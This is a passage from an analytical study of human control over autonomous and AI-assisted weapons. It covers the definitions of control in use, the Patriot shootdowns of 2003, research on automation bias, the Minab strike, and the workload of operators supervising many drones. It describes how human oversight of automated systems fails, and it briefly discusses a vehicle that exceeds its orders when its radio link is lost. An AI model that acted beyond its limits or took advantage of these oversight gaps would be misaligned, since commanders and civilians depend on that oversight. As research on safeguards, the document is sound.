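Several governments prefer other terms to "meaningful human control". The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The British government's 2022 AI strategy for defence rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", according to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*. Hepworth and colleagues report that the UN group of government experts now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

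None of these phrases has a precise, agreed definition, so they differ partly in what a state could defend under each one. Suppose a state wants to launch six radar-hunting munitions over an enemy province, each able to search for several hours.

| Phrase | What a state could argue |
|---|---|
| Meaningful human control over individual attacks | It may launch them only if the commander's information still covers each attack when it happens, which is unlikely over a whole province |
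| Appropriate levels of human judgment | It may launch them if the commander used sound judgement about the weapon, the area and the time, even if nobody supervises them afterwards |
| Context-appropriate human involvement | It may launch them if people took part somewhere, such as in planning, to a degree that suits the situation |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | It may launch them over empty desert with strict limits, but over towns it would have to show that people could still control the result |

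The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 set specific requirements to secure the "appropriate" human judgement in the American phrase. Horowitz and Scharre list these requirements, including realistic tests against an adversary that adapts, safety features in hardware and software, protection against tampering, time limits on operations, and proper training. Most of them resemble Horowitz and Scharre's own third element.

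In a paper for UN delegates in December 2016, Roff argued that "appropriate human judgment" and "meaningful human control" mean essentially the same thing. The American position also holds that legal duties fall on people rather than weapons. Roff is right that the two phrases agree about who is responsible, but they can differ about when that person must be involved. A commander can finish judging before the launch, whereas control suggests being able to influence what happens afterwards. Vignard, quoted by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, similarly prefers "control" to the "more passive" word "judgment".

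Making the requirement depend on context is sensible, but it risks letting the state that uses the weapon decide what the context requires. British campaigners welcomed the government's acknowledgement that there is a limit to what is acceptable, but complained that its policy lacked detail. The word "meaningful" is just as vague by itself. Article 36's version of meaningful human control is easier to apply, mainly because it lists what an operator must know and do.

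### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They define meaningful human control as an operator directly overseeing a system and being able to intervene, which they consider micromanagement. In their view, it wastes the machine's ability to work alone and slows decisions. It also gives the enemy an obvious weakness to attack, because jamming the radio link cuts off the operator.

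Hepworth and colleagues base their alternative on "mission command", which many Western armies use to direct people. The commander explains a mission's purpose, required result and limits, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. They would treat a machine in roughly the same way, although they accept that a commander and a machine can't trust each other as two soldiers can.

In their example, a robot vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to surgery, and it offers the commander three routes that trade speed against the risk of detection. The commander picks the middle one. The vehicle must put concealment before speed, and must report with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time. When it raises more dust than expected, it slows down, which adds 2–3%. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message to the commander doesn't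 get through, so it starts the detour without waiting for an answer. The commander approves the detour once it is under way.

Hepworth and colleagues see this as the disciplined initiative that commanders expect of a good subordinate. That may be true for an ambulance, since the soldier could die waiting. But a weapon that exceeded its limits because it had lost its radio link might attack people in an area that nobody had checked. The sensible default for a weapon is usually to hold fire, and the commander would have to include that in the orders. The story is also fiction, though Hepworth and colleagues use it to support their view that machines can follow a commander's intent and show bounded initiative. Robert Bunker had earlier answered "yes and no" to that question.

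They also argue against a narrow version of control, in which an operator must watch every move. Roff, Ekelhof, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven all think people can have meaningful control without this. The real disagreement is with Article 36, which says that setting a mission's limits isn't enough.

Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, had introduced the term "meaningful human command" earlier, in a chapter with the same main title. Devitt (2023) is concerned with machines that act too fast for anyone to follow, and with those that do so little for so long that nobody can keep paying attention, such as an underwater vehicle on a long patrol. Devitt proposes doing the thinking beforehand and recording it in an "advance control directive", modelled on the document in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide.

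A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. They would run the mission in simulation, slowing down fast systems and speeding up slow ones so that people could examine each decision. The directive would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather in which it may operate, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, safety procedures, and who is responsible for what. It would also specify what the machine must record for later review. The commander who signs it would need to know the machine in detail, including how it reasons and the conditions under which it stops. More senior commanders would need a summary of the main decisions and limits. Devitt argues that a justified autonomous weapon should have such a directive, but doesn't argue that any particular weapon is justified.

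Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives, the medical precedent, fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and nobody can discuss every possibility in advance. Devitt replies that an army can restrict a machine to a small set of planned actions, and that the machine will not depart from them.

### Does command meet the two conditions?

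Written directives fit the tracing condition well because the person who signs must both understand the machine and accept responsibility for it, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require. A signature proves only that the commander accepts responsibility, so the simulations and tests of the commander's knowledge are essential. Devitt makes the same point using medicine, where a directive carries less weight if it follows a single conversation or if the patient received misleading information.

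Hepworth and colleagues rely more on the chain of command. They argue that a chain of responsibility always exists, because somebody decided to deploy the machine. This satisfies the tracing condition only if that person understood the possible effects. Their approach makes such understanding harder, because they want to shape the machine's decisions with constraints and preferences rather than predict every action.

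Tracking is the harder condition for a directive to meet. Suppose a commander signs a directive for a munition to attack one type of radar inside a marked area for two hours, and to keep 500 metres away from a hospital shown on the map. The munition responds to the commander's reasons as they stood when the directive was signed. If medics set up a field hospital an hour later, the munition has no record of it and may attack a radar beside it. The commander would want the munition to hold off, but nothing in the directive or the munition's sensors would make it do so.

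A machine that understood the purpose of the order might avoid this mistake, which is why one might give it an intent instead of a list of rules. But the more freedom it has to interpret the order, the harder it is for the commander to know what it might do, so better tracking could make tracing worse. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that shared understanding between people and machines is an open research problem.

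Command can meet both conditions when the mission is short, the surroundings are unlikely to change, and the commander knows the machine well. In other missions, someone must be able to update the orders or stop the attack. That restores part of the control that Hepworth and colleagues hoped to do without.

### The device and the attack

Shneiderman's idea of high human control sounds similar to meaningful human control, but his vertical axis rates control over a device, whereas Article 36 was asking about control over individual attacks. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) noticed early on that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks". Its paper *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* warns that "meaningful human control" could then refer to control of a whole weapon system, its critical functions, or each attack, and asks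 people to say which they mean.

A weapon's position on Shneiderman's axis does not determine whether its use is under meaningful human control. The supervised interceptor in the earlier example is high on the axis because its operator approves each attack and can call it off. If the base assigns an untrained operator, or has the operator approve six attacks in the time needed to check four, the design is unchanged but control over some of those attacks is no longer meaningful. A satellite-guided bomb is low on the axis because the pilot has no control after release. The strike may still be under meaningful human control if the planners chose the target carefully, little could change before impact, and the commander who approved it understood the weapon and accepted responsibility.

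A buyer can judge the interceptor's controls by examining and testing the interceptor. To judge whether people will control an attack that uses it, the buyer also needs to know who will operate it, what they will know about the target, how long they will have to decide, and who will be accountable for the result.

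## How well people supervise highly automated weapons

An operator supervising an automated weapon has to notice when it is wrong and stop it in time. The best-documented failures involve the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles, which destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, two British Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, killing both crew members instantly. The Ministry of Defence published the British inquiry's findings in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

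The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their system tracked the Tornado and displayed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent the electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer, but got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. Their rules of engagement let them fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, and they fired.

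The computer had chosen that symbol by comparing the object's flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria. These were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a jet descending towards its base happened to meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

Several things that could have corrected the label failed. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the battery's signal, had a fault, probably in its power supply, and nothing in the cockpit warned the aircrew. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery hadn't loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and knew little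 about what else was flying nearby.

A minute is fairly long in missile defence. The crew's main difficulty was that they had almost nothing to check the label against. The army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But an operator who believes the label has good reason not to wait, because a real anti-radiation missile would destroy the radar and might kill the crew.

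US Central Command, which ran the war, held its own investigation. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's transponder, found no negligence by the Patriot crew and disciplined nobody. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors. One was the transponder, and five concerned Patriot and how the army used it.

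### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted an extra check before the system fired. According to Hawley, units left Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The system could then pick a target but couldn't fire until somebody switched a launcher back to ready. On 2 April, under this arrangement, Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq as the jet flew back to its aircraft carrier. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

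In Hawley's account, nobody meant to fire. Electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The officer directing the battalion's batteries ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer either didn't know or forgot, so the first launcher to become ready fired. When the interceptor neared the nonexistent missile's expected position, it switched on its own sensor, searched, and found the F/A-18.

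Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In that account, one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which recorded the jet's flight path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. The reports made everyone more confident that they were seeing the same missile, and the command centre ordered two launches. Central Command's summary didn't explain how the operators had confused an aircraft with a much faster missile. Hawley's false track would explain the confusion, but the two accounts still differ on whether anyone decided to shoot.

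On either account, the extra human check failed. A second opinion helps only if it adds information that the first one lacked. If Hawley is right, the check depended on an officer remembering which mode several other units were in. If Central Command is right, three groups reviewed the track, and their agreement made the error harder to notice.

The two accounts also differ on blame. Hawley recalls that an army board recommended reprimanding the officer because there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. He thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the army trained them to do. Central Command's spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted.

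### What the reviews concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures were suited to a heavy missile attack but poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft.

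That ratio shows why trusting even a very accurate system can be a mistake. Suppose a system recognises every real missile and mislabels only one friendly flight in 10,000. Over the campaign it would report about 13 missiles, nine of them real and four friendly aircraft. Nearly a third of its missile warnings would be false, even though it almost never misidentifies an aircraft.

The board also criticised the electronic identification system, which had performed poorly in exercises for years, and the weak links between Patriot and other air-defence systems. It wrote that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. It wanted operators to have more control over the system's major actions, which would require new software, displays and training. Automation wasn't the only source of mistakes. In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy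 one.

Hawley mainly criticises the army. In his view, it trusted the system naively, prepared its crews badly, and failed to see that supervising an automated weapon is a different job from operating one. After the 1991 Gulf War, it used less experienced crews and trained them less. Training consisted largely of what the army's own board of inquiry called "rote drills". An operator could qualify by carrying out a procedure correctly without having to judge whether a track made sense. Hawley had warned of these problems in a 1992 paper, and a member of the investigating team later told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

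Boredom made the job harder. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the shootdowns described a crew's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People can't concentrate for hours on a screen where nothing unusual happens. When something does happen, they first have to work out what is going on, which uses up the time they have to intervene. Hawley calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system, in many respects, an "unreasonable performance expectation".

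He doesn't conclude that armies should give up such systems. A crew facing dozens of ballistic missiles at once would be overwhelmed if it tried to approve each shot, and operators who trust the automation too little can also lose the battle. He argues that crews should vary their trust with the situation, learning from experience when the system is usually right and when it needs checking. That learning takes longer than the army has been willing to keep people in the job.

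### Air defence as a precedent

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that Patriot is part of a wider pattern. Their catalogue of 28 air-defence systems, mentioned earlier, records which functions each one automates. They combined it with a close study of four systems that had shot down aircraft by mistake. Besides the Patriot cases, they examined the downing of three airliners: Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020.

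They call human control in such systems "meaningless" in two senses. At the moment of firing, the operator can't deliberate, because the system is too fast and its task too complex. Control has also come to mean less over the decades, as each new automated function left the operator with a little less to do. Air-defence operators became passive monitors through many small engineering choices, without any government deciding that they should, and armed forces came to regard the result as normal.

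Governments negotiating limits on autonomous weapons tend to treat air defence as unproblematic. But if a Patriot crew's role in 2003 counts as acceptable human control, then the same role should be acceptable in a new weapon. Bode and Watts therefore want states to disclose how crews use existing systems before agreeing on what "meaningful" human control requires.

They name three conditions that operators need in order to have meaningful control over a particular attack, as well as being able to abort it:

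- They understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses.
- They understand the situation around the target.
- They are able to question the system's conclusions rather than simply trusting them.

The crew that fired on the Tornado met none of these conditions. They had little training in false alarms, they lacked a full picture of the airspace, and their training discouraged doubt. They could still launch without breaking procedure, which supports Bode and Watts's point that an army can follow its own rules without having much control.

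Bode and Watts chose systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft, so their study shows how supervision fails but not how often. Patriot crews in Iraq also made nine successful engagements. Human involvement hasn't always shrunk, since the US military tightened its procedures after 2003. Bode and Watts call such changes tactical and object that nobody reconsidered whether adding more automation was a good idea. They also warn that strict training is necessary but can't solve the problem, because some limits on supervision come from the speed and complexity of the task.

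### Experiments on automation bias

The Patriot cases are too few to show whether trust in the machine caused the errors or just accompanied them. Experiments can test whether trust causes errors by giving people advice that researchers know is wrong.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested whether people defer to unreliable AI advice in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw brief images, judged whether each showed an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, so its opinion was worthless. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, and they became much less accurate as a result. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. Participants who considered it more intelligent were more likely to follow it.

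The images were hard to judge, and it is normally sensible to take a second opinion when unsure. The participants' mistake was to give that opinion so much weight with no evidence that it was reliable. They weren't trained weapon crews, and a crew would know more about its system's record. But the Patriot crews also knew only part of their system's record, and they were under fire.

Experience with AI seems to affect how much people rely on its advice, but the effect isn't linear. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task with a military setting. People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to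 the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little skill overestimate themselves. They measured what people already knew and didn't test training, so the result doesn't prove that a short course would make operators worse. But it gives armies a reason to test operators after such a course instead of assuming that it helped.

The type of help also matters. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman had 18 people match weapons to targets. The computer either organised the relevant information or recommended decisions, and it was right 60% or 80% of the time. Good advice made people faster. At 80% reliability, the computer's errors reduced accuracy more when it recommended decisions than when it only organised information. At 60%, errors hurt performance with both kinds of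 help.

A likely reason is that a person who receives organised data still has to compare the options. Rovira and colleagues therefore advised designers who can't guarantee reliable recommendations to give users information instead, or at least a way to inspect the raw data behind the recommendations. The Patriot screen did the opposite by showing the crewed Tornado with the symbol for a missile.

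Onnasch and colleagues (2014) reached a similar conclusion in their analysis of 18 experiments, discussed earlier. They found that the harm done by a failure was most likely to grow when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action, the boundary between the second and third of Parasuraman's four stages. Jamieson and Skraaning's criticisms of the analysis still apply, so designers can reasonably use this boundary as a guide, but it may not always hold.

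### Measuring what the operator adds

If operators nearly always follow the machine, they may make little difference to the outcome. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a way to calculate a person's causal responsibility, meaning their actual influence on what happens. This can be far smaller than their formal responsibility.

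Their measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For an event with several possible outcomes, each with probability *p*, the entropy is

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. An event that happens 99% of the time has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, because the outcome is nearly certain.

Take a weapon whose computer labels each object it detects as a target or not a target, after which an operator decides whether to attack. Let Y be the computer's label and Z the outcome, attack or no attack. The operator's share of responsibility is

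Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

The denominator is an observer's uncertainty about the outcome before learning the label, and the numerator is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Any remaining uncertainty must come from the operator. The operator's share is 0 if the observer can predict the outcome with certainty from the label, and 1 if the label doesn't reduce the uncertainty at all. In the general version of the formula, the observer knows everything the machine has measured, inferred and selected, rather than just one label.

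Suppose the computer examines 1,000 objects and labels 200 as targets. An operator approves 198 of the 200 and attacks none of the other 800.

- For the 800 objects, the outcome is certain, so they add no uncertainty.
- For the 200 objects, the operator approves 99%, which gives an entropy of 0.081 bits. They make up a fifth of all objects, so H(Z | Y) is 0.2 × 0.081 = 0.016.
- Overall, the weapon attacks 198 objects in 1,000, which gives H(Z) = 0.718.

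The operator's share is 0.016 / 0.718, or about 2%. The operator has approved every attack, and on paper is responsible for all of them, but anyone who knew the computer's labels could have predicted almost everything the weapon did. Other operators would score as follows:

| Operator | Proposals approved, out of 200 | H(Z given Y) | H(Z) | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 200 | 0 | 0.722 | 0% |
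| Approves nearly everything | 198 | 0.016 | 0.718 | 2% |
| Rejects three in ten after checking | 140 | 0.176 | 0.584 | 30% |
| Tosses a coin for each proposal | 100 | 0.200 | 0.469 | 43% |

The last row shows the formula's main weakness, which is that entropy measures how much a person changes the outcome but not whether the change is an improvement. The operator who tosses a coin gets the highest score because nobody can predict the decisions, even though they have nothing to do with the targets. Douer and Meyer avoid this problem in their own weapon example by assuming a perfectly rational operator who knows exactly how good the machine is.

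With that assumption, the operator's share depends mainly on how well the operator and the machine can each tell targets from other objects. This ability is scored on a scale from signal detection theory, based on how far apart the two kinds of object appear to the observer. If the machine's score is more than twice the operator's, the operator's share falls below 20%, and at more than three times it is close to zero. The share is 40–60% if the two are equally good and 60–80% if they are equally bad, because the operator then gains little from the machine's output.

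The rational operator in this model contributes less as the machine improves, so low human influence needn't be a sign of laziness, which is uncomfortable for anyone who wants human control. If a machine is three times better at the task, an operator who often overruled it would usually make things worse. Douer and Meyer see a danger that people will remain in such systems only to satisfy a regulation and will take the blame for outcomes they hardly affected. They think designers will eventually have to choose between leaving the operator out and limiting the automation.

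A third possibility follows from their model, which is that an operator contributes more by having information the machine lacks. An army can improve the operator's ability relative to the machine's by supplying a second sensor, a map of friendly aircraft or a call to somebody who can see the target. The crew that fired on the Tornado had none of these, so they could have added little even if they had been sceptical.

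The model has two other limits that matter for weapons. It ignores time, so it can give the same score to an operator who must approve each attack and one who can only veto it. In the earlier loitering munition example, the difference between those two arrangements came entirely from proposals the operator didn't answer in time. The measure is also an average, so if one of the two proposals the operator rejected was to attack a school, the 2% understates how much those few seconds mattered.

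### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and uses AI to help staff find and manage targets. People decide what to attack, so Maven isn't an autonomous weapon. The case therefore concerns how well people check a computer's work before a strike, though much about it remains in dispute.

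It is fairly well established that an American missile was involved. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, described a preliminary US military finding, less than two weeks after the strike, that American forces had hit the school through a "targeting error". CBS News was told of a preliminary assessment that the United States was "likely" responsible, had not meant to hit a school, and may have relied on old intelligence that still showed the site as part of a military base. *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, in *The Business Standard*, cites an analysis of images and video which found that at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile had struck the group of buildings.

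The US government has not formally accepted this. The Pentagon still hadn't released its findings, according to an Associated Press investigation that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried in July. The week before, President Trump said he hadn't read the Pentagon's report and added, "I don't think it was us" (Iron Mountain Daily News, 2026). The death toll is also uncertain. Turse reported at least 175 dead, while a UN mission later counted 157.

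The site had been recognisable as a school for years. Satellite images discussed in The Philadelphia Inquirer (March 2026) show that the school had its own entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. It also had a website. Someone who compared the target record with public sources could have found the mistake. Chennamkulath (2026) writes in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the military had not updated its record to reflect changes at the site.

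The AI's contribution is much less clear. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased review in which the Pentagon reportedly blames outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

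Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That is probably right, but it shows little about how well people supervised the system, because a person also made the final decision about the Tornado. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had looked at whether AI models or other software were to blame. It also reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but didn't create targets directly. Nobody has shown publicly that Claude had any part in this strike.

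The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN story in which three sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings to recheck old intelligence. The sources said officials repeatedly ignored these warnings for the sake of "expediency". If this is true, ignoring correct warnings would be a failure of supervision, but not automation bias in the usual sense. The staff could also have trusted the computer's list of targets while ignoring its warnings about the data.

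Readers cannot tell these explanations apart without knowing who reviewed the target, what they saw on their screens, how long they spent on it, and whether anyone who objected could have stopped the strike, and none of this information is public.

The number of targets may have played a part. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Each target could have had more attention than that, since many people work at once and planners can prepare targets well before a war. But former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

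### Remedies and their effects

Some experimental evidence supports training people with a machine that sometimes fails. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this with 24 people running a simulated industrial process. Those who had seen the computer fail on rare occasions during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards. The training reduced the risk that people would follow bad advice but did not eliminate that risk.

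In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues found that pairs were as likely as individuals to follow a wrong instruction from the computer, and as likely to miss a problem that it failed to report. Warning people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but they still missed as many unreported problems. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), the same group found that people made fewer errors of both kinds if they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This modestly supports the view that accountability improves control as well as settling blame afterwards. None of these experiments used weapon crews in combat, where fatigue and fear might outweigh the effect of accountability.

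The army tried several remedies on Patriot, with mixed results. Putting the launchers on standby failed within about ten days. After Patriot shot down a friendly F/A-18, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and they shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war. But Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at them either, so nobody found out how much the restriction would have weakened missile defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too fast for a crew to ask permission to fire.

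The army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators to question the system's labels. According to Hawley in 2017, the army had not lengthened the training much, and crews still moved to other jobs before they became expert. In tests of new Patriot software, similar mistakes still occurred, especially when events departed from the script. The tests don't show whether such mistakes had become rarer.

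Other changes rely less on the operator's alertness. The head of the RAF's Strike Command, who reviewed the Tornado inquiry, recommended that every aircraft check its transponder with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warning respond to every kind of transponder failure. The Defense Science Board proposed safe corridors for returning aircraft. With these measures, fewer friendly aircraft would look like missiles, so operators would have fewer rare errors to catch.

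After Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). No public evidence yet shows whether this works. An AI check could help if it compares each target with recent satellite images and public records, which it could do for thousands of sites faster than staff could. If it draws on the same outdated database as the original recommendation, it will repeat the error and make the people approving the strike more confident, as the second Patriot battery did in Central Command's account of the F/A-18.

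## How many uncrewed vehicles one person can supervise

Armed forces have long wanted one person to supervise several uncrewed vehicles. In 2007, according to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, each Predator and each of the smaller Shadows still had a crew of two. Draper and colleagues give the example of moving from three operators per vehicle to one operator for every three vehicles, which would cut the number of operators a fleet needs by almost 90%.

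Engineers use the term "fan-out" for the number of vehicles one operator can supervise without losing performance. This number depends on how often each vehicle needs help and how long the help takes. For weapons, it also depends heavily on what the operator is expected to do.

### Neglect, interaction and waiting

The basic estimate uses neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a vehicle performs acceptably with nobody attending to it. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to correct a problem, including working out what is wrong, deciding what to do and sending the command.

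Suppose a drone can search for 180 seconds before it needs a new route, and the operator takes 30 seconds to give it one. During those 180 seconds the operator can help six other drones, so the total is seven. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, proposed the general rule:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 180 / 30 + 1 = 7.

This estimate is too high. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, point out that it assumes that vehicles need help one at a time and get it immediately, and that the operator is never idle while a vehicle needs something and always attends to the right one. With seven drones, the operator in the example would also be working for the whole of each 210-second cycle. Several experiments found that performance falls significantly when operators are busy more than 70% of the time. Five drones would keep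 this operator busy 71% of the time, so four is the most that stays under that threshold.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the estimate by adding the time a vehicle spends waiting for attention. A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs anything. If the drones in the example wait 30 seconds on average, the fan-out drops from seven to four:

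fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1 = 180 / (30 + 30) + 1 = 4.

Cummings and Mitchell meant this as an upper limit rather than an accurate prediction. One reason for caution is that each extra drone lengthens the queue for the others, so a waiting time measured with four drones will probably underestimate the wait with eight.

Both formulas also assume that the vehicles are all alike. An operator who switches from a surveillance aircraft to an underwater vehicle needs time to recall what the underwater vehicle was doing. Nehme and Cummings simulated mixed teams and found that the effect of mixing vehicles depended heavily on how busy the mix kept the operator. A mixed team could do better than a uniform one if it left the operator with less to do.

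### What went wrong first

Mary Cummings tested 42 US Navy personnel on a simulation of the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that an operator can redirect in flight. Participants supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles, which flew themselves unless a participant redirected them to an urgent target. With 16 missiles, participants performed significantly worse on three measures. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* therefore gives 12 as the most missiles that an operator controlled effectively.

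The simulation included a chat window where participants received questions from a superior, such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by a certain time. The experimenters repeatedly told participants that redirecting missiles came first and that chat was the least important task. Cummings (2004), in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, reports that many nevertheless answered all their messages before dealing with an urgent target. Those who were still answering messages ten seconds after an alert had lower overall scores. The correlation was only −0.29, and Cummings had not planned the analysis in advance, so it is suggestive at most. Real operators also have to answer messages, so a capacity measured without messages is likely to be too high.

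Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment used four simulated aircraft attacking enemy air defences. Each of the 12 participants used one of four versions of the control screen:

- a table of times and targets
- the same information as a coloured timeline
- the timeline with warnings of busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them
- the timeline with automatic arming and firing, which the participant had 30 seconds to veto.

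Each participant completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. In the simulation, an aircraft waited on average 82 seconds while the participant worked on its problem, 35 seconds while the participant dealt with another aircraft, and 264 seconds when the participant hadn't noticed a problem. Some participants forgot to fire and left an aircraft circling, and others let one fly into a danger area. Failures to notice accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

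Including the waiting time cut the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the screen, with the smallest cut for automatic firing. In the harder session, participants using the screen that offered suggestions did surprisingly badly, struggling even with four aircraft, because they became absorbed in improving the schedule and neglected the aircraft.

Only three people used each screen, so the percentages are rough. The experimenters also had to infer what participants had noticed. They counted a delay as a failure to notice if an aircraft needed help and the participant was doing nothing on the screen, but some of that time may have been spent thinking. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge capacity by how busy operators look, because an operator who looks relaxed may have overlooked a problem.

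### Why the limits vary so much

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* compares the largest number of vehicles that operators handled in several studies. In all of them, automation kept the vehicles in stable flight. The studies differed in how much of the remaining work they left to the operator:

| Vehicles | Who navigated | Who made decisions about the mission | Most vehicles |
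|---|---|---|---|
| Small reconnaissance aircraft | Operator | Operator | 1 |
| The same, with an autopilot | Computer, with approval | Operator | 2 |
| Simulated combat aircraft | Computer, with approval | Computer, with approval | 4 |
| Strike aircraft | Computer, with approval | Operator chose from the computer's options or approved its proposal | 5 |
| Search munitions | Computer alone | Computer, with approval or subject to veto | 8 |
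| Airliners under air traffic control | Computer, subject to veto | Not applicable | 11 |
| Tomahawk missiles | Computer alone | Computer, with approval | 12 |

The comparison is approximate because the researchers assigned these levels afterwards, using studies designed for other purposes, and experts generally judged by observation whether performance was acceptable. In it, operators managed four or five vehicles when they approved both the navigation and the mission decisions, and eight or more only when the computer navigated alone or subject to the operator's veto.

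The Tomahawk figure is particularly useful because the operators still approved decisions about targets. They could supervise twelve missiles because they had almost nothing else to do. A cruise missile flies fast and doesn't come back, so operators have little time or fuel to work with if they want to make changes, and they don't have to plan its return. The same people would probably have managed fewer vehicles if they had been supervising aircraft that had to search, wait and land.

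In the simulation, the eight search munitions (a type of loitering munition) depended on a different assumption, which was that they could detect targets and choose among themselves which one would attack. Munitions in service in 2007 couldn't yet do this.

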